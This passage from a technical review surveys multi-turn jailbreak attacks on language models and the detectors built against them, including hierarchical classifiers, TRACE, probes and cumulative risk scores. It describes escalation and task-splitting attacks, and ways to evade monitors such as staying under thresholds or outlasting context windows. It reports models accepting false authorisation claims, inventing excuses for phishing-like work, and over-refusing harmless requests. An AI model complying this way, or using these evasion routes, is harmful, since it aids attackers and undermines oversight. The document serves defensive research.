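A model's failure rate on single prompts did not reliably predict its failure rate over several turns. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. Five of those did worse over several turns, including GPT-5.4, which rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The other three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did better, and one of them had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study even though it failed on about a third of the single prompts. Model settings also mattered. The failure rate of xAI's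 Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same researchers reported in November 2025 that openly available models were two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts. They say the pattern also holds for closed models, though the Nova results are a clear exception.

These figures don't measure how common pivots are or how well a detector could find them. Conley and Chang deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that products add. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of additional turns, and a multi-turn attack that keeps rephrasing an openly harmful request contains no pivot. The multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, and the average conversation contained nearly five attacks. The study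 still gives an operator good reason to test models over several turns and to repeat the test after changing a setting.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a chemistry student asks why some compounds are unstable, then about particular compounds, and then about temperatures and quantities. The topic and apparent purpose stay the same while the possible harm increases. Specific questions are a normal part of learning chemistry, so they are weak evidence of bad intent.

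Miah and colleagues describe a method that suits this situation. Before choosing a level, their model sets out the strongest case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the strongest case for a harmful one, then rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. This is meant to keep it from refusing just because the subject is sensitive, or complying just because the wording is innocent. If both readings of the student's questions scored 6, level 3 would be reasonable. The model could keep explaining why the compounds are unstable but leave out a working procedure, without accusing the student of anything.

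A novelist has a good reason to ask about dark subjects, and a sudden change of tone may only mean that the story has reached a murder. A scene in which a character prepares a poison needs a few convincing details, but not a working method. If the novelist asks the model to confirm that the method would work, she is asking for more than the scene requires. She may simply care about accuracy, but a working method would be just as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else.

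The authorised security tester is the most difficult of the four cases. The tester breaks into a client's systems with the client's permission and may ask exactly what a criminal would ask. They differ only in that permission, which is given outside the conversation, so a permission written by the user is only a claim, wherever the system stores it. Cisco Talos found that models often accepted a user's claim to own the systems without any verification. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a related case from the same research, in which a fraud operator stored a blanket authorisation that applied to every later session.

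The text of a conversation can still contain evidence against a claim. In another Talos case, a model described a bulk-mail project as close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator said the recipients were his own users. The dataset names pointed to other companies' customers, which was reason to doubt him, but the model invented an innocent explanation for them.

Refusing all such work also hurts defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and gives the example of a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. An operator could instead verify a tester's employer and permission when opening the account. That would be more reliable than using a classifier to infer them from the conversation, although a verified tester could still misuse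 the access.

The earlier example of a parent who moves from cleaning products to asking which ones are poisonous shows several signs of a pivot. The change is abrupt, and the message may mention both a child and a poison. But a good answer would tell her to call a poison centre immediately and have the container ready. This helps a frightened parent and gives almost nothing to someone who intends harm, so the model doesn't need to determine which of them is asking. A refusal could delay treatment.

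### Judging the answer instead of the user

The text of a conversation can make one purpose more probable than another, but it can't prove what the user intends. An honest tester and a criminal could type the same conversation word for word, and any detector that reads only the text would have to give both the same risk score.

Let p be the share of people sending a given conversation who intend harm, H the harm that results from helping one of them, and B the benefit of helping one of the others. Refusing is better than answering when

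p × H > (1 − p) × B

If five in every thousand users intend harm, p is 0.005, and refusal makes sense only if the harm H is more than 199 times the benefit B. Making a letter ruder falls well below that threshold, and providing a method for killing large numbers of people far exceeds it. A stated reason may lower p somewhat, but anyone can make one up. H varies enormously between answers, and a model can lower it by leaving out the dangerous part, without learning anything more about the user.

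*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that takes this approach. Training penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, which can include redirecting the user to something safer. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on dual-use requests than the earlier model o3, made less severe mistakes and was considerably more helpful. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the paper also reports controlled experiments that support the same conclusion.

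Misjudging purpose can also keep harmless users from getting information they need. Zheng and colleagues found this by listing the information each harmless user needed and counting how much of it 14 models provided.

| What the user did | Share of the needed information provided, by model |
|---|---|
| Asked the harmful-looking question only | 10.5–37.6% |
| Followed up without explaining | 15.3–49.6% |
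| Explained the purpose in the first message | 25.1–72.1% |
| Explained it in later messages | 37.0–75.2% |

The models plainly had more of the information than they gave at first. But every explanation in the study was true, because the researchers took the purposes from examples that people had checked. A deployed model has no such assurance, and the same willingness to believe an explanation would help someone who lied. Explanations also came with higher harm scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst reply in a conversation scored on average 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than the first reply when users explained themselves, and 0.2 to 1.8 points higher when they didn't. No model's average reached 4, where the researchers consider a reply harmful. (Some increase is inevitable, since the worst of several replies can't score lower than the first.)

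The main objection to judging answers, which also applies to scanning segments, is that harmless pieces can add up to something harmful. Five answers might each have a risk score of 0.05 but score 0.9 together. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports this problem in image generation, where a series of pictures can tell a hateful story that no single picture contains. It recommends monitoring the conversation while the model produces the images and checking the finished story.

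A filter can take account of this by measuring what each new answer adds to the earlier ones:

added harm = harm of all answers including the new one − harm of the earlier answers

If the first four answers together score 0.3 and the fifth brings the total to 0.9, the fifth adds 0.6, even though it scores only 0.05 by itself. The filter could then withhold the fifth answer after allowing the first four. The calculation is simple, but the filter needs access to all five answers and enough information about the subject to recognize what they provide in combination. The chemistry student might also collect the same five answers over a term for ordinary reasons. Withholding one answer disrupts the student's work less than ending the conversation, and the refusal message can identify what was withheld without assuming why the student asked.

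## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A filter must read all five answers to judge what the fifth adds to the first four, and it also needs the earlier turns to detect most pivots to harm. A guard model that scores each message by itself will therefore miss many of these pivots. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from published multi-turn attacks.

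Reading the earlier messages also protects harmless users from being wrongly flagged. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) runs one detector on the same recorded conversations in two ways, scoring each user message either alone or together with the user's earlier messages. In both cases, one flagged message was enough to flag the conversation.

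| | Each message alone | With the user's earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations missed | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 51.2% | 22.0% |

Including the conversation history reduced misses by only two percentage points but more than halved false alarms, likely in part because a short follow-up question can look suspicious without the earlier messages that explain it. The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a set of only 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless. A false-positive rate of 22% would also still be too high for blocking. Another classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the history, so extra context does not help a detector with an unsuitable threshold.

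### The cost of reading everything at once

The simplest way to use the history is to join all the turns into one text and classify that. The main objection is cost. In each layer of a standard language model, self-attention compares every token with every other, so

comparisons per layer = (number of tokens)²

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation with 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. Reading the whole conversation once takes about 37.7 million comparisons between tokens per layer. A classifier that reread the conversation so far after every turn would make about 321 million per layer in total.

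If the classifier encodes each turn separately, it needs only 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer. It can also save the result for each turn and never read that turn again.

Splitting the conversation saves less total computation than these figures suggest, because a model also does work on each token that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In an encoder of the size that Hu and colleagues use, the comparisons make up roughly a little over half of the computation for 6,144 tokens. Splitting would therefore reduce the computation for a single reading by slightly more than half, rather than by a factor of 24.

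The objection is also weaker for guard models that read from left to right, because they can store their work on the earlier turns and process only the new text. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of caching to check an answer against the whole conversation while the main model is still writing the answer. The extra computation is a stronger reason to avoid joining the turns when a classifier reads in both directions, because each new turn can change how it represents all the earlier ones. Dilution is another reason not to join the turns.

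A classifier that reads only the most recent turns uses less compute, but Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that an attacker can spread a request over more turns than the classifier reads.

### Zscaler's hierarchical detector

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security vendor Zscaler, built a detector that first reads turns and then compares them. It works as follows:

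1. An encoder with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately, with a marker for whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It produces one list of 768 numbers that summarises the turn and another list for each token.
2. A smaller network of four layers receives the summaries, along with the position and speaker of each turn. It compares every summary with all the others, which allows it to detect escalation or a return to a subject that the assistant had refused to discuss.
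3. Each layer of that network also looks back at the lists for individual tokens, so a revealing phrase can count even if the summary of its turn has lost it.
4. The network combines the turns into one representation of the conversation and converts it into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The network decides which turns and words matter by giving them attention weights. If mᵢ is a score for how well turn i matches what the network has learned to look for, then

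weight of turn i = exp(mᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(mⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the turns. Four turns with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3 get weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.87. A plain average would give each of them 0.25, so three ordinary turns would outweigh the important one.

Going back to the words takes little compute because only the turn summaries are compared with them. With 24 turns and one extra summary for the whole conversation, each layer makes 25 × 6,144, or about 154,000, comparisons. The detector doesn't use the assistant's final reply, so an operator can run it before the main model answers the latest message.

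### Training data and results

The training set contained 98,626 conversations, of which 48,339 were attacks. The harmless ones came from four collections of ordinary chats, plus hard negatives written for the purpose. Like many attacks, these hard negatives grew more complex, ran long or contained polite follow-ups, but they never became harmful.

Of the 14,038 conversations in the test set, 5,856 were attacks and 8,182 were harmless. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with several general language models prompted to act as judges. In one setup, Llama 3.3 70B received only the four most recent turns. Another setup used the same model to check the full conversation three times, once each for the user's intent, possible harm and known attack patterns, and flagged the conversation if any check was positive.

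| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 90.6% |
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 95.9% |

The hierarchical detector missed about 465 attacks and wrongly flagged about 230 harmless conversations. Opus 4.7 missed about 1,270 and wrongly flagged about 475. (Attacks make up 42% of the test set, so precision would be lower in real traffic.)

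The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.87 for Opus 4.7 and 0.94 for its own detector. But the recall and precision it gives for Opus 4.7 work out to an F1 of 0.84, so the abstract probably understates the detector's lead as 0.07 when it is about 0.10.

### What each part contributes

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the network and tested the result on the same conversations.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
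|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at words only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing the turns contributes most to recall. Without that step, the detector misses more than a fifth of the attacks, even though it can still consult every word. Looking back at the words mainly prevents false alarms. Removing that step lowers recall by only about one point but nearly doubles the false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary instructional conversations can have the same overall shape as an escalating attack. The detector would then need the words to tell them apart.

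The averaging version has the lowest recall, for the same reason that averaging segment scores works badly. It also helps explain the lead over the prompted models. It cannot compare turns, yet its recall of 75.6% and false-positive rate of 4.6% are close to those of Opus 4.7. Training on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations was apparently enough to bring a small and rather crude classifier near the level of a much larger model that was not trained on them. Comparing turns accounted for the rest of the lead.

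The number of layers mattered much less. Recall was 90.3% with one layer and stayed between 89.8% and 92.1% with one to five layers. Hu and colleagues report the four-layer version as their main result, and it also had the highest recall on the test set. If they chose it for that reason, the recall they report is slightly inflated.

### How well the test supports the figures

Zscaler built both the detector and the test. Its researchers call the test conversations out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training data, but the two sets have a lot in common. Four collections of ordinary chats that were also used for training supply 81% of the harmless test conversations. About 55% of the test attacks are synthetic, generated by the researchers to fill gaps in existing collections, and both sets contain synthetic hard negatives. To prevent leakage, the researchers removed test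 conversations that had exactly the same opening, ending, or first or last user message as a training conversation. This would not remove paraphrases or conversations that follow the same plan in different words.

A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising a generator's writing style or the subjects that tend to appear in attacks. *SafeDream* pairs its attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics, so recognising the topic is not enough. Hu and colleagues include some harmless conversations about security and other sensitive subjects, but do not match topics throughout.

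The overall recall also doesn't show how well the detector handles each form of pivot. Half of the 48,339 training attacks disguise a harmful request with an innocent-sounding purpose. Only 903 insert a sudden request into a harmless conversation, and only 253 ask the model to recast earlier material as something harmful. The test set contains 729 sudden requests and 469 recasting attacks, so it has more examples of recasting than the training set.

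The appendix lists how many conversations came from each source but gives no results by attack type. The detector missed about 465 attacks, so it could have missed nearly all 469 recasting attacks and still achieved the reported recall. Nothing in the paper suggests that it did, but an operator worried about recasting attacks would have to test the detector on them separately.

The false-positive rate has the same limitation. About 1,440 of the harmless test conversations were hard negatives or dealt with sensitive subjects. If all of the roughly 230 false alarms came from that group, its false-positive rate would be about 16%, and the rate for ordinary chats would be zero. The group's true rate is probably lower, but the overall rate of 2.8% is a poor guide to how often the detector would flag a security tester's or chemistry student's conversations.

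Truncation is a more practical weakness. The detector reads at most 256 tokens of each turn and only the latest 24 turns. The test conversations average 9.3 turns and 1,962 tokens, or about 210 tokens per turn, so many messages probably exceed the limit, and a pasted contract would exceed it by a wide margin. The detector is therefore unsuited to stuffed messages, and an operator would need segment scanning or some other check for the text it discards. In conversations longer than 24 turns, the detector also doesn't see the opening, on which a later request may depend.

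The paper also defines its labels inconsistently. In the training set, a conversation counts as an attack if the user manipulated the assistant into producing harmful content. But the paper also says that some of its source datasets count failed attempts as attacks while others count only successes, and that it follows each dataset's own definition. Two similar conversations could therefore have opposite labels if they came from different datasets. Because the detector doesn't see the final reply, it may also have to predict whether the assistant will comply.

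Albrethsen and colleagues at the company Highflame built DeepContext, a detector that offers a rough comparison. It also encodes turns separately, but updates a running summary of the conversation after each one. They trained it on 437,058 conversations and tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two existing guard models, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. DeepContext took less than 20 milliseconds to run.

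F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, so DeepContext's 0.84 is not directly comparable with Zscaler's 0.94. With 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, Zscaler's recall and false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.91. Even the adjusted comparison doesn't show which detector is better, because one test may contain harder conversations. Each company also evaluated its own detector, and some of DeepContext's test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, though the samples were different.

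### Language models as judges of a conversation

Prompting a general model to judge a conversation requires no training data, and an operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. In Zscaler's test, the recall of the Claude models rose from 59.1% for Sonnet 4 to 78.3% for Opus 4.7, so newer models may already have narrowed the gap with the trained detector. Zscaler gives little detail about how it prompted the models. It also trained the detector on its own definition of an attack, while the general models worked from instructions, which gives the detector an advantage.

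Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested prompted models on a more difficult subject, cybersecurity, where harmful requests and legitimate defensive work look very much alike. They used synthetic conversations that escalated into open requests for attacks, along with hard negatives that developed in a similar way but stayed harmless. They also tested probes, which add almost no computation even on a long conversation because the main model has already processed the text.

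| Detector | Escalating attacks missed | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 21% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 27% | 15% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 26% | 11% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 63% | 8% |

Flash flagged 0.3% of short requests unrelated to cybersecurity, and Pro flagged 0.2%. The rates of 20% and 13% therefore reflect how closely the hard negatives resembled attacks. They are also imprecise, since every rate in that column is consistent with a test of only 61 conversations, where one false alarm changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. Eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the results, so better wording may not solve the problem.

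Unlike in Zscaler's test, a prompted model missed fewer attacks than the trained detector the researchers selected. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, and weighted those false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The prompted models gave a verdict without an adjustable threshold. The averaging probe also did badly here, and on very long inputs it missed 99% of attacks, which supports Zscaler's finding that averaging across a conversation works poorly.

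An operator can also train a language model to act as the judge. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that reads each part of an answer in its full conversational context. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate per attempt roughly halved. With so few discoveries, the difference could be due to chance. Two equally vulnerable systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time.

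The new classifier required about 50% more computation than the old pair, although later versions of the system sharply reduced the computation needed. The testers were looking for methods that would extract answers to many questions about weapons. The study does not report how many of their attempts involved a pivot.

### Reasoning about the conversation in words

In TRACE, Miah and colleagues train the main model to assess the conversation itself instead of using a separate detector. Before every answer, the model writes an assessment that the user does not see. It first looks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as emotional pressure, a gradual narrowing toward harm, or persistence after a refusal, and identifies the turns that contain them. It then weighs the harmless and harmful readings of the conversation, assigns one of the five levels described earlier, and replies accordingly.

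The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations generated by five automated methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Miah and colleagues split each conversation into one example per user message, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments. Two graduate students independently checked 200 of these assessments. Their choices of action agreed with each other at 0.92 and with Claude's at 0.81 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the labels are reasonably good, but any systematic mistake Claude made would pass to the trained model.

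The model, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate 12,500 of these examples. A second stage used another 5,700 and rewarded the model for assigning the correct level, identifying signs of manipulation correctly and replying suitably. This stage penalized placing a conversation one level too low twice as heavily as placing it one level too high, which encourages caution. To counteract this, it penalized refusing a harmless request as heavily as answering it with harmful content.

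Miah and colleagues tested TRACE against seven multi-turn attack methods, each with 120 harmful requests. They also measured how often it fully answered harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, given the whole conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF, a filter that tracks the conversation's embeddings | 50.6% | 87.5% |
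| STAIR, which reasons before answering | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE after the first stage | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE after both stages | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Giving an existing guard model the whole conversation helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. STAIR stopped many more, but it also withheld a full answer to nearly half of the harmless prompts. It was trained on single prompts rather than conversations, and Miah and colleagues found that it often refused based on a prompt's subject rather than the user's intent.

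TRACE was the best defence against six of the seven attacks. STAIR did better against the other, which succeeded 10.0% of the time against STAIR and 14.2% against TRACE, a difference of only five requests. Two of the attacks were absent from TRACE's training data and succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, so the training carried over to them fairly well. The same procedure reduced the average attack success rate against another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

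TRACE identified at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first user message and in 85% by the seventh, which is promising for early warning. It found almost no signs in ordinary conversations, but those didn't involve sensitive subjects and so were easy to tell apart from attacks.

The 93.3% is limited evidence about false alarms because the harmless prompts were single messages. The test doesn't measure how often TRACE would refuse someone whose harmless conversation gradually becomes more sensitive. Training on 600 such conversations may reduce these refusals, but only a test on similar conversations could confirm that.

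### Recorded conversations and live attacks

Zscaler's recall and TRACE's attack success rate are not directly comparable. Zscaler's detector classified recorded conversations, in which the user's messages were already fixed. The attackers in the TRACE tests could respond to each refusal by rephrasing the request or starting again, and they needed only one success.

*D-Judge* (2026) tested several existing defences, including guard models that check single turns and two detectors that track the conversation, against five multi-turn attacks. The best was a single-turn guard, Qwen3Guard, which reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.3% to only 40.4%, so reading the history doesn't guarantee better protection. The paper attributes the limited reduction to attackers being free to try another turn after one is blocked. Its own method reduced the rate to 8.6% by rewriting the model's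 replies to disrupt the automated scoring that such attackers use to improve their next attempt.

The figures from Zscaler's test do not show how its detector would perform against someone who kept trying until a conversation passed. TRACE's results are more informative on this point, but its attackers did not know about the assessment or the list of eleven signs. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about them could write messages that avoid the listed signs or try to manipulate the assessment.

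TRACE makes users wait while it writes an assessment before each answer, averaging 251 tokens in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. Over twelve answers in an ordinary conversation, that adds about 3,000 tokens that the user never sees. Zscaler's detector writes no text and is far smaller than the main model, so it should be faster, although Hu and colleagues report no running times. It can also work alongside a closed model, whereas TRACE requires an operator who can retrain the main model. However, TRACE gives written reasons for each refusal, which a reviewer can check when a user complains, while Zscaler's detector gives only a probability.

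## Risk scores that are updated turn by turn

A filter in a live product has to decide after every user message whether to let the model answer. It has only the conversation so far, whereas a detector that classifies recorded conversations can use the whole conversation. If a user asks an odd question at message 3, the filter has to decide without knowing whether the question is the first step of an attack or an ordinary digression.

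### Detection delay

Detection delay measures how late an alarm comes:

detection delay = number of the message that triggers the alarm − number of the message where the pivot occurs

The delay is counted in user messages only. If the pivot comes at message 4 and the alarm at message 6, the delay is two messages, and the model has already answered messages 4 and 5. With a delay of zero, the filter stops the first harmful request before the model responds to it.

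The delay depends on how the operator defines a pivot, as in the earlier example of gradual escalation. The average delay also leaves out missed attacks, so it means little without recall. A detector that catches half of all attacks immediately and misses the rest has an average delay of zero.

*One Turn Too Late* introduces TurnGate, a monitor that looks for the earliest turn at which the model's answer, combined with its earlier answers, would give the user enough to do harm. The alarm should come at that turn, because an earlier one is a premature refusal and a later one comes after the user already has enough. The paper's dataset marks this turn in each attack and includes harmless conversations that resemble the attacks. According to the abstract, TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than existing methods and keeps unnecessary refusals low. TurnGate evaluates candidate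 answers, so the model has to write each answer before the monitor can decide whether to release it.

A filter can flag a harmful conversation sooner, before the model has answered as many messages, by acting on weaker evidence. This also raises more false alarms, because harmless conversations contain weak evidence too. Changing the threshold reduces either the delay or the false alarms but increases the other, while better scores can reduce both.

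### Adding up the scores

*SafeDream* applies the cumulative-sum rule, described earlier for entropy, to the risk scores of successive messages. The table shows the rule applied to three invented conversations, with an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm when the total reaches 0.6.

| User message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation: score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
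| Gradual escalation: total | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Sudden request: score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sudden request: total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Chemistry student: score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chemistry student: total | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The gradual escalation triggers the alarm at message 6. A filter that scored each message separately, with a limit of 0.7, would never flag this conversation. The sudden request also triggers the alarm at message 6, but the single-message limit would have worked just as well there. The student's total rises by 0.05 with every question and reaches 0.6 at message 12, which triggers a false alarm.

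Other settings change when each alarm comes:

| Allowance | Threshold | Gradual escalation | Sudden request | Chemistry student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Message 5 | Message 6 | Message 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | Message 6 | Message 6 | Message 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Message 6 | No alarm by message 6 | Message 15 |
| 0.35 | 0.4 | Message 6 | Message 6 | Never |

The settings in the last row look best because they catch both attacks and never flag the student, but they would also never flag an attacker whose messages all scored 0.35 or less. The allowance is the level of risk a user can maintain indefinitely, and the threshold is how much the user can exceed it before the alarm. The last row is also more sensitive to a single message, since a score of 0.75 triggers the alarm, compared with 0.85 under the original settings. The parent who suddenly asks which cleaning products are poisonous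 might score 0.8, which would trigger the alarm only under the last row's settings.

The original settings would not flag that lone 0.8 score, even though it exceeds the single-message limit of 0.7. An operator who wants to catch such messages has to run both checks and accept false alarms from both.

The total also depends on what each score covers. Suppose the guard model scores the whole conversation so far, and one alarming remark at message 3 raises its score to 0.4 from then on. The total grows by 0.15 at every message and triggers an alarm at message 6, only because the rule has counted the same remark four times. Scoring each message alone avoids this but misses requests that depend on earlier messages. A reasonable compromise is to let the guard read the history but score only what the newest message adds.

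### Resetting and forgetting

Averaging all the scores so far would give an attacker a reason to chat harmlessly first. If five messages score 0.1 and the sixth scores 0.9, the average is 0.23. If fifty harmless messages come before the same request, the average is only 0.12. The cumulative sum is 0.65 in both cases because it cannot fall below zero, so harmless messages cannot build up a negative total that offsets a later harmful request. Without that floor, fifty harmless messages would lower the total to −7.5.

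A weighted average that gradually forgets old scores avoids most of this problem too:

new average = w × new score + (1 − w) × previous average

With w set to 0.3 and a starting value of 0.1, the average reaches 0.40 at message 6 of the gradual escalation and 0.34 for the sudden request. The student's average approaches 0.3 but never exceeds it, so a threshold of 0.33 would flag the other two conversations but not the student's. As with the higher allowance, anyone whose average stays just below the threshold can continue indefinitely.

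Letting a risk score fall over time protects a user who made one dark joke an hour ago, but it also lets an attacker wait for the score to drop. In the weighted average, the weight of earlier messages falls by about half every two messages. In the cumulative sum, each message that scores 0.1 lowers a positive total by 0.15, so three such harmless messages would erase the 0.45 that the gradual escalation had built up by message 5. Neither rule suits cases where the model has already given away part of something dangerous, because the user still has that part however harmless the later messages are. The measure of added harm described earlier suits such cases better.

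An operator also needs a rule for adjusting the total after a false alarm. If a reviewer clears the student at message 12 but the total stays at 0.6, every further question scored at 0.3 triggers another alarm. Resetting the total to zero postpones the next alarm to message 24, and resetting it to 0.3 postpones it to message 18. A full reset interrupts the student less often, but an attacker who gets past the reviewer also starts again from zero.

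### How early there is anything to detect

No setting can produce a timely alarm if the early messages contain no evidence. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) examined how soon evidence appears. The study used one method of gradual escalation to simulate 7,525 attacks on four models. It turned every message into an embedding, so each conversation became a path through the embedding space. A simple classifier used features of that path, such as its length and the timing of unusual steps, to predict whether the attack would succeed.

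The classifier's AUROC on whole conversations was 0.99, but almost all of that came from the number of turns, because attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded and otherwise continued to a fixed limit. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs made no difference, since the length of the path contained nearly the same information. When the researchers compared only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

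The classifier picks up some of this weaker signal early, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the first two exchanges alone. Llama Guard 4, which judges content, scored 0.57 on all six exchanges and 0.49, about the same as guessing, on the first four. But the classifier is far too inaccurate to act on alone. The reported precision and recall for its best version imply that it caught 68% of the attacks that later succeeded and flagged about 40% of those that failed.

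The study shows how easily length can distort a test of any detector that adds up scores across turns. If the attacks in a test set are longer than the harmless conversations, the running total has more chances to reach its threshold in the attacks, and the detector will look better than it is. The study contains no ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show how early a filter could distinguish an attacker from a harmless user.

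The results for TRACE are more encouraging. Miah and colleagues found signs of manipulation in most attacks by the seventh message, although the model may already have given several answers by then.

### The neural barrier function

A cumulative sum uses a fixed formula to update the total. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) instead trains small neural networks to update it. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers describe a machine by its state, such as its position and speed. A barrier function marks the states the machine must avoid, including those that are still safe but could lead to a crash on the next move.

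In their method the state is a summary of the conversation, and every user message moves it. The filter works as follows:

1. A sentence-embedding model turns the user's message into 768 numbers.
2. A safety predictor reads this embedding and the state before the message. It estimates how likely the model's reply is to fall into each of five levels of harm, where level 5 is unsafe.
3. The filter calculates a margin from these probabilities and blocks the message if the margin is too high.
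4. If the message passes, another network combines it with the old state to produce the new one, which also has 768 numbers.

The margin is

margin = probability of level 5 − highest probability among levels 1 to 4

and the filter blocks the message when margin + η ≥ 0, where η is a small safety allowance. If the five probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.25, the margin is 0.02 and the filter blocks the message, even though it considers an unsafe reply only 25% likely.

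During training, another network predicts the embedding of the model's reply from the state and the message. This encourages the state to retain whatever in the conversation affects the reply. In live use, the state depends only on the user's messages, so the filter doesn't take into account whether the model refused or complied with the last request. The filter also needs no access to the model, so it can be used with closed models.

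Strictly, a conversation is inside the barrier only if no plausible next message could lead to an unsafe reply. Nobody can list every plausible next message, so the filter checks only the one that arrives. The paper includes a proof that the conversation remains safe under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee safety against a real attacker, because the practical version assumes that the predictor is right and that the attacks used for training are the worst an attacker could send.

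The training data came from 5,327 attack conversations that four automated methods produced with GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 2,250 of the attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o rated the harm of each reply. One part of the training treats all but the last three turns of each attack as still safe and penalises the predictor for positive margins on those turns. Without this part, the average success rate of three attack methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo, with η at zero, rose from 41% to 55%.

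The table shows how η affected GPT-4o. The attack figures are averages over three methods and 200 harmful requests. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and MTBench rates helpfulness over several turns on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Filter setting | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | MTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.0% | 87.0 | 9.35 |
| η = 0 | 44.7% | 85.1 | 9.23 |
| η = 0.0001 | 45.0% | 84.1 | 9.19 |
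| η = 0.001 | 20.7% | 62.7 | 8.77 |

Only the strictest setting greatly reduces attacks, and it makes the model much less useful. The test marked every blocked exam question as wrong, so the fall in score from 87.0 to 62.7 means the filter blocked about 28% of the questions GPT-4o would have answered correctly. With η at zero, it blocked about 2% of them.

Such a small change in η can matter because many margins are very close to zero. In one example conversation, the margin was about −0.56 at the first message, −0.0010 at the third and 0.0002 at the sixth, and the filter blocked the sixth message. With η at 0.001, the third message, which was still an ordinary question about films, would have been borderline.

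The filter did worse on MMLU's exam questions than on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, where GPT-4o's refusals rose only from 0.4% to 2.6% at the strictest setting. Hu, Robey and Liu attribute the loss on MMLU to unfamiliar general knowledge presented without context. The training data probably contributed too, since it all came from attack conversations, whose harmless parts were the filter's only harmless examples. Adding ordinary conversations to the training set would be an obvious improvement.

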